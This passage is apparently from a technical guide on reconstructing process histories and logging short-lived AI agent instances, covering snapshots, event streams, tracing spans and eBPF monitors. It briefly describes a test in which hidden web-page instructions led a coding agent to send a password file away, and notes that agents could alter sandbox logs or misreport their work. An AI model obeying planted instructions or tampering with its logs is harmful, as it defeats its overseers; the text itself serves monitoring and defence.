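| Method | Each day | 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Event stream | 1.3 GB | 117 GB |
| Listing every minute | 65 MB | 5.8 GB |
| Listing every second | 3.9 GB | 350 GB |
| Listing every 0.21 seconds | 18.5 GB | 1.7 TB |

The event stream takes about 20 times as much space as a listing every minute, but only a third as much as a listing every second. A listing every three seconds would take about as much space as the event stream, but would still miss more than 90% of processes that last 0.2 seconds.

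Compression reduces these amounts, especially for repetitive data. In a kernel build that Sekar and colleagues recorded, gzip reduced eAudit's log from 605 to 178 megabytes and sysdig's from 5 gigabytes to 619 megabytes. Listings should compress even better, since most lines repeat from one listing to the next.

Recording every file operation takes far more storage. Three minutes of the mail-server test produced 9 gigabytes in sysdig and 26 in auditd, both in text form. Even at a tenth of that activity, sysdig would write more than 400 gigabytes a day. On many Linux systems, the system journal also collects audit records, and this second copy can add to the total unnoticed. The osquery guide recommends turning that collection off on busy machines.

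## Combining an event stream with periodic snapshots

Even an event stream that drops no events gives an incomplete list of running processes, because it has no start records for those already running when recording began. On a server, these often include the database, the web server and any malware an intruder installed earlier. A snapshot taken when recording begins fills this gap.

If the recorder loses a process's exit record, the process appears to run forever. Suppose a machine starts ten processes a second and the recorder loses one exit record in a thousand. After a day, the list of running processes could include 864 that have already exited, probably more than the number actually running. PID reuse clears some of these stale entries, since a new start record with the same PID shows that the earlier process has ended. With a PID limit of 32,768, the kernel returns to the same PID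 after about 55 minutes at this rate, and the number of stale entries levels off at about 33. With a limit of four million, this takes nearly five days, and the number levels off at about 4,000.

According to Falco's guide, a history of process starts is not equivalent to the current process tree. Comparing the list of running processes with a fresh snapshot every minute would remove entries for exited processes after 30 seconds on average, so at most moments the list would contain no such entries.

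### Opening the stream first

The order of the steps matters when the recorder starts:

1. Open the event stream and hold the incoming events in a buffer.
2. Take a snapshot.
3. Apply the buffered events to the snapshot, then continue with new events as they arrive.
4. Take another snapshot at regular intervals and reconcile it with the list.

If the snapshot comes first, neither it nor the stream records changes that happen after the snapshot but before the stream opens. In this example, the two steps are half a second apart.

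| What happens | Snapshot at 12:00:00.0, stream from 12:00:00.5 | Stream from 12:00:00.0, snapshot at 12:00:00.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A curl command runs from 12:00:00.1 to 12:00:00.3 | No trace | Start and exit records |
| A backdoor starts at 12:00:00.2 and keeps running | No trace | Start record and snapshot entry |
| A backup job that began at 11:00 exits at 12:00:00.4 | Snapshot entry but no exit record | Exit record |

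With the snapshot first, the backdoor stays off the list until the next snapshot, and the backup job becomes a ghost.

When the recorder opens the stream before taking the snapshot, the two sources overlap, so it has to recognise duplicates. It can match the backdoor's start record with its snapshot entry by PID and start time. If a process in the snapshot also has an exit record in the buffer, the recorder marks it as ended. The backup job has an exit record but no start record or snapshot entry, so it started before the stream opened and ended before the scan reached it.

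The collector must keep reading events while the scan runs. During a burst of 20,000 records a second, stopping for the 0.836 seconds that ps took in Vagin's test would leave about 16,700 records waiting, twice as many as a Linux Audit queue with a limit of 8,192 can hold.

Programs that watch files have the same problem. The Linux manual page *inotify(7)* describes a kernel feature that reports changes in a directory but not in its subdirectories. By the time a program starts watching a new subdirectory, files may already exist there, so the page recommends scanning it immediately after adding the watch. If the event queue overflows, the kernel always adds an overflow event, and the program may have to rebuild its list of files. A process recorder should likewise take a new snapshot as soon as it detects lost records, without waiting for the next scheduled one.

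The starting snapshot must also be kept as long as the events that depend on it. According to the manual for LTTng, a Linux tracing tool, the record of the starting state may be lost when the tool rotates its trace files, and LTTng has a command to record the state again. An administrator who keeps process logs for 90 days and deletes the oldest file each day can avoid this problem by saving a full snapshot at the start of every file.

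Some recorders skip the starting snapshot and look up each process when it first does something. owLSM's *Process Cache* describes a security monitor that treats any process missing from its cache as having started before monitoring began, and fills in the details from the kernel's own data. This approach avoids an initial scan, but a process is not recorded while it does nothing. If the monitor missed a process's start event, it would also misclassify a new process as an old one. Comparing the process's start time with the time monitoring began would distinguish the two cases.

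### Explaining the differences

Before comparing the list with a new snapshot, the recorder should apply every event up to the end of the scan. Otherwise it will treat events that are still in the buffer as lost records. The remaining differences have a limited number of likely causes:

| Event stream | Snapshot | Likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| Running | Absent | Lost exit record; start or exit during the scan; listing options that omit the process; malware hiding it |
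| No record | Present | Start before recording began; lost or filtered start record; fork without exec in a stream of execs; full tracking table |
| Exited | Present, same start time | Zombie whose parent hasn't collected its exit status |
| Running or exited | Same PID, later start time | Reused PID and a lost start record for the new process |
| One parent | Another parent | Adoption after the original parent exited |
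| One program or set of arguments | Another | Lost record of a later exec; process that changed its own name or arguments |
| One container | Another or none | Failed or incorrect enrichment |

If the stream shows a process as still running but the snapshot doesn't include it, the stream has usually lost the exit record. But a shell that is still starting new commands can't have exited. If no snapshot includes that shell, the investigator should check the options and permissions used to take the snapshots, and consider whether malware is hiding the process.

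When a collector's tracking table is full, a process's start record can appear to have been lost even though the event reached the collector. Trend Micro describes a server where its security agent reached its limit of 20,000 processes in February 2026 and repeatedly logged that it had hit capacity and bypassed the event. Falco counts the process starts it drops because its table is full, and separately counts failed attempts to store process data, so an administrator can tell whether the loss happened at the table.

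A difference between the process details taken from snapshots and those taken from events can reveal a fault in how the recorder handles events. An engineer at Sysdig found that the tracing tool sysdig assigned some PHP server processes to the correct container only if they were already running when it started, because it then read their details from /proc. For processes that started later, it relied on events and assigned the wrong container. The engineer traced the problem to the event that created these processes, which was not the usual clone call. A customer's recording did not show the fault because it contained only processes that had started before sysdig.

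When the recorder corrects its list of running processes, it should save each correction as a new record and leave the original events unchanged. If a process is still listed because its exit record was lost, and it appears in the 12:04 snapshot but not the 12:05 one, it exited between the two, and the correction should give that range instead of an invented time. A process with a lost start record is easier to restore because the snapshot includes its exact start time, although the parent shown may be a process that adopted it after its original parent exited.

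### Losses that leave no mismatch

A later snapshot cannot restore a process whose start and exit records were both lost. The process is missing from both the list built from events and the snapshot, so comparing them does not reveal the loss.

In the earlier example of an overloaded collector, about 40% of the 5-millisecond processes left no record and 1% left only one. Reconciliation can detect the 1% with incomplete histories, but not the 40% with no record.

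The recorder can stop for 30 seconds between two snapshots without causing a mismatch in the next comparison, as long as every process that started during the gap also ended during it and no older process exited. Reconciliation therefore keeps the list of running processes accurate, but a comparison without mismatches is weak evidence that the history is complete.

### Velociraptor's process tracker

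The process tracker in Velociraptor, an open-source tool for monitoring and investigating computers, combines process events with process listings. In *The Velociraptor process tracker*, Cohen (2022) demonstrates the tracker on a simulated break-in. He used PsExec, a tool often used to run programs on other Windows machines, to open a PowerShell command shell with system privileges. From that shell he ran ping, downloaded a script with curl and started Notepad, which stood in for a malicious program.

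Cohen looked at Notepad in Process Hacker, which displays running processes as a tree, and saw no parent because the parent had exited. Velociraptor's tracker still had records of the earlier processes and showed that PsExec's service had started PowerShell, which had started Notepad. It also listed ping and curl as PowerShell's other children, although curl had exited. An investigator who began with only the suspicious program could therefore work back to how the intruder got in and find the download.

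Velociraptor's *Windows.Events.TrackProcesses* contains the query for this mode. The query takes process starts from Sysmon event 1 and exits from event 5, and requests a full process listing every 60 seconds. The listing adds processes that were running before the tracker started and lets the tracker correct its list regularly.

The tracker can also work without Sysmon:

| Mode | Source of starts and exits | Full listing | Chance of recording a 0.2-second command |
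|---|---|---|---|
| Sysmon | Sysmon events | Every 60 seconds | High, unless Sysmon excludes or loses the event |
| Windows kernel events | Windows event tracing | Every 60 seconds | High, unless the event is lost |
| Listings only | Differences between listings | Every 60 seconds by default | 1 in 300 |
| Fallback | None | When someone runs a query | Only if it is running at that moment |

The kernel-event mode was added after Cohen's article. In Velociraptor's *Windows.Events.TrackProcessesETW*, the program's full path usually arrives in a separate event after the process starts, so the tracker issues the start record again with the path added. Counting update records instead of processes would therefore overstate the number of starts. The tracker's page offers a setting for the polling interval, but the setting has no effect because the query always uses 60 seconds.

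Cohen says that Velociraptor's listings-only mode, *Windows.Events.TrackProcessesBasic*, uses very few resources but may miss short-lived processes. In his example, it would have found PowerShell if a listing was taken while PowerShell was running, but a curl command lasting half a second would have had less than a 1% chance of appearing. The tracker keeps a record of processes from earlier listings, so it could still connect Notepad to PowerShell after PowerShell exited.

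If the administrator hasn't enabled any of these modes, Velociraptor falls back to an ordinary process listing. Query writers don't need a separate version for each mode, but the fallback results contain no exited processes. An investigator therefore has to check which mode was active before treating curl's absence as evidence that it didn't run.

The Sysmon mode comes with a link to a Sysmon configuration published under the name SwiftOnSecurity. An administrator should check which process starts and exits that configuration excludes. A missing exit would leave a finished process in the tracker until the next process listing, but if the start of a short command is excluded, the tracker would normally never show that command with its name and arguments.

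On Linux, Velociraptor's *Linux.Events.TrackProcesses* uses eBPF to collect exec and exit events, and also lists processes every 60 seconds. It doesn't collect forks, so if a process never calls exec, the tracker has its start details only if the process appears in a listing. The events give the time of the exec as the start time, while the listing gives the process's creation time, so anyone matching exported records from the two sources needs to allow for start times that can differ.

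The tracker is a cache that, according to Velociraptor's *process_tracker*, holds 10,000 records by default and removes older ones to make room. At ten new processes a second, that is less than 17 minutes of history, so an investigator who arrives the next morning may find that PowerShell's record is gone. The administrator can increase the limit, and the event-based modes have an option to send every update to Velociraptor's server. Cohen points out that the tracker also has to be running before the incident.

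### Keeping reused PIDs apart

Windows reuses PIDs aggressively, according to Cohen. Suppose PowerShell, running as PID 5124, starts Notepad and exits, and Windows then gives 5124 to a web browser. A tool that looks up Notepad's parent by PID alone would wrongly report that the browser started Notepad.

Velociraptor identifies each process by PID and start time. When a browser starts with PID 5124, which PowerShell had used earlier, the tracker renames PowerShell's entry to 5124 followed by PowerShell's start time. It also updates every reference to that entry, including the one in Notepad's entry. The browser's entry is then stored under 5124 alone.

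Many other tools give each process an identifier that never changes. Elastic, which makes log-analysis software, calls this common practice and suggests using Sysmon's process GUID or a hash of identifying details. Cohen explains that this would not suit Velociraptor because much of the data it needs to link to processes contains only a PID. For example, the Windows event for a DNS query (a request for a site's network address) identifies the requesting program only by PID. Velociraptor can look up the program immediately because it keeps the plain PID for the current process.

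The lookup can still return the wrong process if the event arrives late, as can a late lookup in /proc. If PowerShell made a DNS query just before it exited, and Velociraptor processed the event after the browser had been assigned the same PID, a search for PID 5124 would return the browser. Comparing the event time with the process's start time catches this error too.

### Running test processes

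An administrator can estimate how many processes leave no record by running a set of labelled commands and counting the labels that never appear in the log. The `/bin/true` commands used earlier to check for missing arguments also work for this test.

If the recorder misses a share *p* of such processes, the chance that all 300 independent tests appear in the log is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

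$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

With no misses in 300 tests, the administrator can therefore be 95% confident that the recorder misses less than about 1% of such processes. A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of tests. Any misses raise the limit:

| Missed out of 300 | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% |
| 5 | 3.5% |

On a machine that starts ten processes a second, a 1% limit on the miss rate still allows up to 8,640 missed processes a day. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a miss.

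The tests also have to run when losses are likely. In the earlier example of a 3-second burst, the recorder lost almost 4% of an hour's records within about two seconds, but a test record written at a random moment in that hour would have only a 0.02% chance of being lost. If the 300 tests were spread over many such hours, there would be about a 94% chance that all of them succeeded, and the administrator would wrongly conclude that the loss rate was below 1%.

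To avoid this, a script can read the kernel's fork count and run one test for every 1,000 forks, so that more tests run when the machine is busy. At ten forks a second, 300 tests would take a little over eight hours. The tests should also resemble the processes that matter, because a `/bin/true` command run by an administrator outside any container can't reveal a filter that excludes a particular program or a fault that affects only containers.

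### Comparing two independent records

A comparison of two separate recorders uses the machine's real processes instead of artificial ones. Suppose an eBPF recorder has 9,400 processes for one day, process accounting has 9,000, and 8,800 are in both. Process accounting caught 8,800 of the 9,400 processes in the eBPF record, or 93.6%. If it caught the same share of all processes, its 9,000 records imply a total of about 9,614:

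$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{9{,}400 \times 9{,}000}{8{,}800} \approx 9{,}614$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of processes in the two records, and $m$ is the number in both. This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, which ecologists use to estimate the size of an animal population by marking some animals, releasing them and counting the marked ones in a second catch.

| | In process accounting | Not in process accounting |
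|---|---|---|
| **In the eBPF record** | 8,800 | 600 |
| **Not in the eBPF record** | 200 | about 14 |

The two records together contain 9,600 different processes, so about 14 are in neither. The eBPF recorder appears to have caught about 98% of the processes, and the two methods together almost all of them.

The estimate depends on the recorders missing processes independently. If an overloaded machine caused both to lose the same 400 additional processes, the numbers in the calculation would not change, so the estimate would still be 9,614. But the true total would be about 10,014, and 414 processes would be in neither record.

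Two recorders don't need a common fault to miss the same processes. It is enough that both find short-lived processes harder to catch. In this example, each recorder independently catches half of the short processes and 99% of the long ones:

| | Short | Long | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| In the first record | 500 | 8,910 | 9,410 |
| In the second record | 500 | 8,910 | 9,410 |
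| In both | 250 | 8,821 | 9,071 |
| Estimated total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 9,762 |

The estimate for all the processes together implies that about 13 are in neither record, but the real number is about 251. The processes in both records are mostly long-lived, so the overlap makes each recorder look better at catching short processes than it is. Estimating the two groups separately and adding the results gives the right total here. In practice, some processes in each group will still be harder to catch than others, so the estimate will usually still be somewhat low.

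Matching errors have the opposite effect. If slightly different start times prevented the analyst from matching 100 of the 8,800 processes found in both sources, the estimated total would rise to 9,724. The two sources must also cover the same kinds of process. If the eBPF recorder logs only execs, the analyst should first remove accounting records flagged as processes that forked but never called exec.

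The two recorders should share as little as possible. Process accounting and an eBPF recorder are a good pair because the kernel writes accounting records directly to a file without using the eBPF buffer. But if both files are on the same disk, a full disk can stop both recorders. Two eBPF recorders are a worse choice because a shortage of processor time can make both collectors fall behind. If the eBPF recorder logs forks, comparing its log with the kernel's fork count can reveal a shared loss that the estimate misses.

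## Recording AI agents that run for seconds

Because some agent instances never start a process, the records of their starts and ends have to come from the harness, a tracing system or the platform that creates their sandboxes. These sources include both snapshots and event streams:

| Record | Type | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Agent inventory | Snapshot | Approved agents, with their owners and permissions |
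| List of running instances or sandboxes | Snapshot | Whatever is running at that moment |
| Harness hooks | Events | Starts and ends of sessions, sub-agents and tool calls |
| Spans | Events, normally sent after the operation ends | Start, end and parent of each operation |
| Sandbox-creation log | Events | Creation and removal of each container or virtual machine |

### Agent inventories

An agent inventory, or registry, is a list of the agents an organisation uses. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine recommends recording each agent's unique identity, named owner, approval record and credentials.

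An entry like this normally describes a type of agent. If a code-review agent runs 1,000 times in a day, the inventory has a single entry for it. An investigator can use the entry to find out who is responsible for an instance, but not when it ran or how many others ran at the same time.

A list of running instances resembles a process listing and misses short instances for the same reason. Suppose a platform lists its running instances every 5 minutes, and 1,000 instances that last 20 seconds each start at random times during the day. By the formula for periodic listings, each instance has a 20/300 chance of appearing, so the lists include about 67 instances and miss about 933.

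The instances of a swarm don't start at random times, because a parent often starts many of them together. The average is still 67, but the result of a single run can be very different:

| How the 1,000 instances run | Instances in the lists |
|---|---|
| At random times during the day | About 67 |
| All at once, for 20 seconds | None in 93% of cases, otherwise all 1,000 |
| 50 at a time, for 400 seconds | 50 in two cases out of three, otherwise 100 |

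The last row is the most misleading because a list of 50 instances looks like a complete record of a team of 50, with no sign that another 950 ran.

### How long agents run

Twenty seconds is short for a coding task, but not unusually so. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports the length of turns in Claude Code, measured from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months. The 99.9th percentile changed much more, rising from at most 25 minutes in early October 2025 to more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, then falling somewhat.

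*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar median from an independent sample of 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. The last column below gives the chance that something of median length appears in a list made every 5 minutes.

| | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | Chance of appearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User request, from prompt to answer | 38.3 s | 6.4 min | 43.9 min | 13% |
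| Model output in one step | 4.9 s | 20.2 s | 1.3 min | 1.6% |
| Tool call | 0.3 s | 13.6 s | 3.6 min | 0.1% |

The average request took 4.3 minutes, almost seven times the median, because a few requests ran for a very long time. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by jellyfishresearch, reports that whole Claude Code sessions had a median length of one minute and a 99th percentile of 27 minutes. Outsiders can't check those figures because they come from a company's private dataset.

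An agent instance can last for one turn or several. A developer's session keeps its context between requests, so one instance may work through ten turns in an afternoon. But an instance that ends after answering one task, as many in a swarm do, should last about as long as a single turn.

Published figures for sub-agents (instances that another instance starts) are scarcer. Zhu and colleagues note that calls to the Claude tool that starts them can take minutes. *AOS-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents handle changing workloads, found that the median trial started no sub-agents in any of the systems. On one workload of 30 tasks, however, Claude Opus delegated 20 times and DeepSeek never did. The Codex harness had no tool for delegation, so its sub-agent count was unavailable rather than zero. Anyone counting instances from logs needs to make the same distinction.

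Length bias also affects snapshots of tool calls. In the data from Zhu and colleagues, about 70% of Claude's calls finished within a second. The 4.9% that lasted more than a minute took up 92% of all tool time, so a snapshot of the calls in progress would consist almost entirely of them.

A tool call can last longer than the processes it starts, so using its length as the lifetime of a process would be a mistake. Codex logs both the total time for a call and the time its tool spent executing. Across the calls with both figures, total time was 418 hours and execution time was 342 hours. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the difference includes waiting for permission and starting the shell.

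Tools accounted for about 60% of the time users waited for an answer. *AgentCgroup* (2026) reports that the operating system's part of coding tasks took a similar share of the time, 55–60%, in one benchmark. For much of the remaining time, the instance is waiting for the model, so a process recorder has nothing to record.

### Start and end records from the harness

The harness is the best source of these records because it creates the instances. Claude Code can run an administrator's own program, called a hook, at set points in its work. These are the most useful events in Anthropic's *Hooks reference*:

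| Event | When the hook runs |
|---|---|
| SessionStart, SessionEnd | When a session begins or resumes, and when it ends |
| SubagentStart, SubagentStop | When a sub-agent starts and finishes |
| PreToolUse | Before a tool call, which the hook can block |
| PostToolUse, PostToolUseFailure | After a tool call succeeds or fails |
| StopFailure | When an error from the model's server ends a turn |

When a sub-agent calls a tool, the data sent to the hook includes the sub-agent's own ID. An analyst can therefore separate the work of ten sub-agents even if they all run inside one harness process.

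Counting SessionStart events overcounts sessions, because the hook also runs when a user resumes a session and when the harness shortens a long conversation to make room for more. Each event includes the reason the hook ran, so an analyst can count only the new sessions.

End records are less reliable. If a user cancels a running tool, the failure hook doesn't run, so the log has a start with no matching end. The transcript does contain a message about the interruption. Pressing Esc also cancels any PostToolUse hook still running, perhaps before it has saved its record. If the operating system kills the harness, no more hooks run.

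A hook installed in the settings in a user's home directory records only local Claude Code sessions, because sessions in Anthropic's cloud don't read those settings. An organisation can instead put the hook in its managed settings, where users can't switch it off through their own settings.

Claude Code has a notification for when a background session finishes or fails, but it appears only while the user has a particular screen open. A recorder based on this notification would miss every session that ended while that screen was closed.

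Container platforms provide a separate record of sandboxes. In Docker, for example, `docker ps` lists running containers, while `docker events` reports each container as it starts and stops. Docker keeps only a limited number of past events, so a recorder has to save them as they arrive. The saved events give an independent count of instances only if each instance has its own container, because 50 instances sharing a container produce a single start record.

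### Spans from instances that are killed

Many harnesses record their work as spans. OpenTelemetry is a widely used open standard for this, with libraries for many programming languages. The harness opens a span when an instance starts, opens nested spans for model and tool calls, and closes the outer span when the instance ends. Spans with the same trace ID form one trace, which may cover an entire swarm.

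The tracing server normally receives a span only after the operation ends, even though the span contains a start time. According to OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK*, the two standard components for passing spans on handle only finished spans. If an instance and the process holding its span are killed together, the span is lost.

Suppose an instance finishes one tool call after 6 seconds and is killed after 12. The server may have a span for that tool call, with a parent ID that matches nothing else in the database. An investigator who searches for spans with missing parents can infer that the instance existed. If the instance had been killed after 4 seconds, the server would have no spans from it.

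A harness that runs outside the sandbox can still close the span and mark it as failed when the sandbox fails.

A developer can also add a component that acts when a span starts. OpenTelemetry provides a function for this and mentions using it to print a list of active spans at regular intervals. That list would be another snapshot, but the function could also write a start record immediately. Because the function runs inside the program that started the span, the specification warns against making it wait. It is therefore unsuitable for confirming that a remote server has stored the record before the instance continues.

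### Spans that never leave the machine

Finished spans can be lost too. To reduce network traffic, a harness usually sends spans in batches. By default, OpenTelemetry waits until 512 spans are ready or 5 seconds have passed. If a harness process runs for 2 seconds and exits without sending its waiting spans, the server receives none of them.

The span for the whole instance is especially likely to be lost because it closes after all the spans inside it, so it is always in the last batch. If a database has many tool calls but few completed instances, it may be missing these final batches.

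The remedy is to shut down the tracing library before exiting, which sends the remaining spans. The library also has a command to send them at any time. OpenTelemetry recommends this command only when necessary, such as on cloud platforms that may suspend a program as soon as it has handled a request. Short-lived agents on these platforms are one such case. Neither method works if the process is killed without warning.

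The library also drops spans that arrive when its queue of waiting spans is full. The queue holds 2,048 by default. If the server stops responding, the library may wait 30 seconds before giving up on a batch. A harness that finishes 100 spans a second would fill the queue in about 20 seconds and lose roughly 950 spans in the remaining 10.

### Sampling a swarm

Tracing can produce a lot of data, so administrators often keep only a sample. With OpenTelemetry's default settings, a harness that starts a new trace records everything. If the administrator lowers this to 10% of traces, the library chooses at random whether to record each trace when it starts, and the spans inside the trace normally follow that choice.

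For a swarm that shares one trace, there is therefore a 90% chance that none of it is recorded, however many instances it has. If each instance has a trace of its own, at least one is likely to be recorded once the swarm has more than a few members:

| Instances in the swarm | No record, one shared trace | No record, separate traces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% |
| 50 | 90% | 0.5% |
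| 1,000 | 90% | practically 0% |

Making the sampling decision separately in each instance doesn't help if the instances share a trace. The usual samplers base the decision on the trace ID, so every instance with the same ID should get the same result. OpenTelemetry is replacing its older sampler, partly because the exact calculation was never specified and could differ between programming languages, but the new sampler also uses the trace ID.

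Separate traces would show that a swarm ran, but on average 900 of 1,000 instances would still be missing. Separate traces would also break the connection between parent and child unless the harness added a link. A span can hold only 128 links by default, so if the parent's span linked to 1,000 children, the library could discard 872 of the links. It is safer for each child to link to its parent.

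Sampling 10% of a large number of tool calls is a reasonable way to measure how fast they are, but sampling is a poor way to establish which instances existed. The administrator should record the start and end of every instance, and can save space by sampling the details of model and tool calls.

### Connecting agents to their processes

Even a complete trace covers only the operations that the harness reports. If an instance runs a script, the trace may contain a single tool call even though the script starts hundreds of processes. Several research groups have used eBPF to connect traces to the processes that agents start.

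*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reads the agent's exchanges with the model at the point where the encryption library handles them as plain text. It also records the processes that the agent starts and selected system calls. It infers which model response led to which action from the process tree, the time between the two and any matching text, such as a file name. Another AI model then reviews the combined record for signs of trouble.

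In one test, a web page contained hidden instructions that led a coding agent to send a password file to another server. AgentSight recorded 521 events, which it merged into 37, and the reviewing model identified the attack. In another test, AgentSight followed six Claude Code sub-agents and found them delaying each other by locking the same files. These demonstrations don't show how often the tool would miss or misinterpret an action.

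When many agents run at once, timing is less useful for linking an action to the model response that caused it. AgentSight looks for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model response. If 50 instances run in one harness and each gets a response every 5 seconds, about five responses arrive in any half-second. The tool would then have to rely on matching text, which is less helpful when the instances run similar commands.

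AgentSight also ignores a script that an agent writes and schedules to run later, such as in an hour. The system's scheduler starts the script, so the new process is not a descendant of the agent in the process tree.

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, address this by marking files as well as processes. Their tool doesn't read any model text. It applies these rules in the kernel:

- A new process inherits its parent's mark.
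- When a marked process writes to a file, the file gets the mark.
- When a process reads a marked file, the process gets the mark.
- When a marked child exits, the tool links it to its parent and marks the parent too.

The last rule is for short-lived helpers. Suppose an unmarked monitoring script starts `cat`, which reads a file that an agent wrote and exits a few milliseconds later. The script then writes the contents to its own log. Without the rule, only `cat` would be marked, and nothing would connect the agent to the log.

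The rule can also produce false connections, because the parent gets the mark even if it never used the child's output. If the original parent has already exited, the tool may link the child to its adoptive parent instead.

In the test, an agent's script wrote a file, another process renamed it, and an unrelated monitoring script read it through `cat`. Langfuse, a tool that traces agents from inside the harness, recorded nothing after the agent's own part. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, across two processor types and two versions of the tool. The chain was designed to use these rules, so the result shows they work as intended, but not how much of an ordinary agent's activity they would capture.

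Cui and colleagues measured Agent-Warden's overhead by repeating a cycle of starting processes and handling files 1,000 times. Agent-Warden added 0.2–3.5% to the running time, with the highest figure on the slower ARM machine. On the other machine, the two versions added 0.2% and 1.1%, with standard deviations of more than one percentage point, so the slowdown there is too small for this test to measure well.

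Bao and colleagues' recorder, AgentLoupe, combines the two approaches. It reads the model text, numbers each new prompt, and passes that number on to the processes, files and network connections that the resulting actions touch. In a test with a scheduled script, it traced a later network connection back to the prompt that had led the agent to write the script. In another test, it linked a session that planted an instruction in a file to a later session that carried it out.

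| | AgentSight | Agent-Warden | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads model text | Yes | No | Yes |
| Follows a file to an unrelated process | No | Yes | Yes |
| Added running time | 0.4–4.9% | 0.2–3.5% | 4.5–8.0% |

The times come from different workloads, but Bao and colleagues also ran AgentSight on theirs. Its overhead was 1.7–4.5%, averaging 2.9%, the same average that Zheng and colleagues had reported. AgentSight's overhead is therefore fairly well established, at least for one agent at a time.

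AgentLoupe's accuracy is much less certain. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how often it attaches a number to the wrong action or fails to attach one. AgentLoupe gives the number to the program thread that sent the prompt, so the match could be ambiguous when a harness runs dozens of instances on one thread. Neither of their case studies involved a swarm.

### Instances that start no processes

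Some instances consist only of calls to a model. The harness process starts before such an instance and keeps running after it ends, so there is no fork, exec or exit to record. The harness may even reuse an open network connection. An investigator with only the kernel's events could see that the harness exchanged encrypted data with a server, but not whether it ran one instance or twenty.

Reading the text at the encryption library makes each model call visible, but the calls still have to be grouped into instances. Three calls could belong to one instance or to three. Anthropic, which receives the full text of every call to its models, writes that it has no reliable way to link independent requests from its customers' software into sessions. It can link requests from Claude Code because it makes the harness.

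If the harness runs in a provider's cloud, the customer's machines may have no record of any of this. The only dependable solution is for the harness to give each agent instance an ID and attach it to every model and tool call.

### A minimal record for each instance

Two short entries for each instance are enough to establish that it ran, when it ran and what started it:

```
{"event":"start", "id":"a-0417", "parent":"a-0001",
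 "time":"2026-10-05T14:03:07.214Z", "task":"t-88", "sandbox":"c-52"}
{"event":"end", "id":"a-0417",
 "time":"2026-10-05T14:03:27.590Z", "reason":"cancelled by parent"}
```

The harness should store the start entry before the instance takes its first action, so that an instance killed a moment later still has a record. Waiting for a log server to confirm the entry might take 10 milliseconds, about 0.2% of the time the model typically needs for one step.

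Claude Code's hooks can enforce most of this. A SubagentStart hook can send the start entry, and a PreToolUse hook can block the first tool call until the log server confirms the entry. The PreToolUse hook must explicitly deny the call if there is no confirmation because, according to Anthropic, a hook that finishes without a decision leaves the call to the normal permission process, which may allow it. Under strict enforcement, agents stop working when the log server is down, so an administrator may prefer to reserve it for agents with access to important systems.

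The entries should be stored outside the sandbox, because an instance that controls its sandbox may be able to change or delete files there, and many platforms destroy the sandbox as soon as the task is done. The harness should also fill in the fields itself, because the model may give the wrong answer if asked which instance started it.

The parent's ID lets readers reconstruct the tree even when a parent ends before its children. It also helps if each parent's end entry includes the number of instances it started. If that number is 1,000 and the log has only 997 matching start entries, three are missing.

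The reason for ending should at least show whether the instance finished, failed, was stopped by something else or ran out of time. An instance that is killed can't write its own end entry, so the harness or a separate supervising program must write it. If the supervisor only notices later that the instance has gone, it should record a range of possible end times, as for a process whose exit record was lost.

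### Logging only the parent

Recording every sub-agent may seem excessive when the parent's transcript already contains each request to start one and the answer it returned. Most sub-agents do routine work, and their transcripts can contain private messages, source code or passwords.

The amount of data depends on what the harness saves. Suppose 1,000 instances each make four model calls. The medians from Zhu and colleagues suggest that each call adds about 1,100 tokens (pieces of text of about four characters) to the transcript. Assume also that each call sends the model 30,000 tokens of context:

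| What the harness saves | Total for 1,000 instances |
|---|---|
| Start and end entries, 300 bytes each | 0.6 MB |
| Transcripts, with shared instructions saved once | About 17 MB |
| The full context with every model call | About 480 MB |

Volume therefore justifies leaving out the full context of each call, but not the start and end entries.

Privacy is a stronger argument, but it applies mainly to the text. Before publishing their data, Zhu and colleagues removed all messages and tool output and replaced names with pseudonyms, but kept the times and the length of each text. Other researchers can still use the data to measure how long tool calls took. Start and end entries don't need message text either, but they can reveal when a particular employee was working, so an organisation should limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

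The parent's transcript also has gaps that matter to an investigator. It contains what a sub-agent reported, which may differ from what the sub-agent did. If a sub-agent starts further instances or exchanges messages with others, as agents did in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the parent may have no record of it. If the parent is killed, its transcript may end while sub-agents are still running.

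Infosecurity Magazine argues that an agent that summarises public documents needs less logging than one that can move money or change records. This is sensible for transcripts and tool output, but start and end entries are small enough to keep for every instance. Keeping them all is useful because an organisation may learn only afterwards which instances caused harm.

### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

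The event-logging rule in the European Union's AI Act applies only to AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as those used to select job applicants or assess people's credit. An agent that writes code would not normally be in this group.

Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify when the system could pose a risk or has changed substantially, and must support monitoring once it is in use. Other articles require the companies that provide and use the system to keep the logs they control for at least six months in most cases.

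The article doesn't mention agent instances. It requires a start and end time for each use only for certain systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. For other high-risk systems, a provider has to decide which events are relevant. If a hiring agent gives each application to a separate sub-agent, it would be hard to monitor the system properly without a record of each sub-agent, but a provider could argue that the article doesn't require one.

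These duties were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to the uses listed in the Act, including hiring and credit, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

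## Reconstructing the OpenAI agent swarm of July 2026

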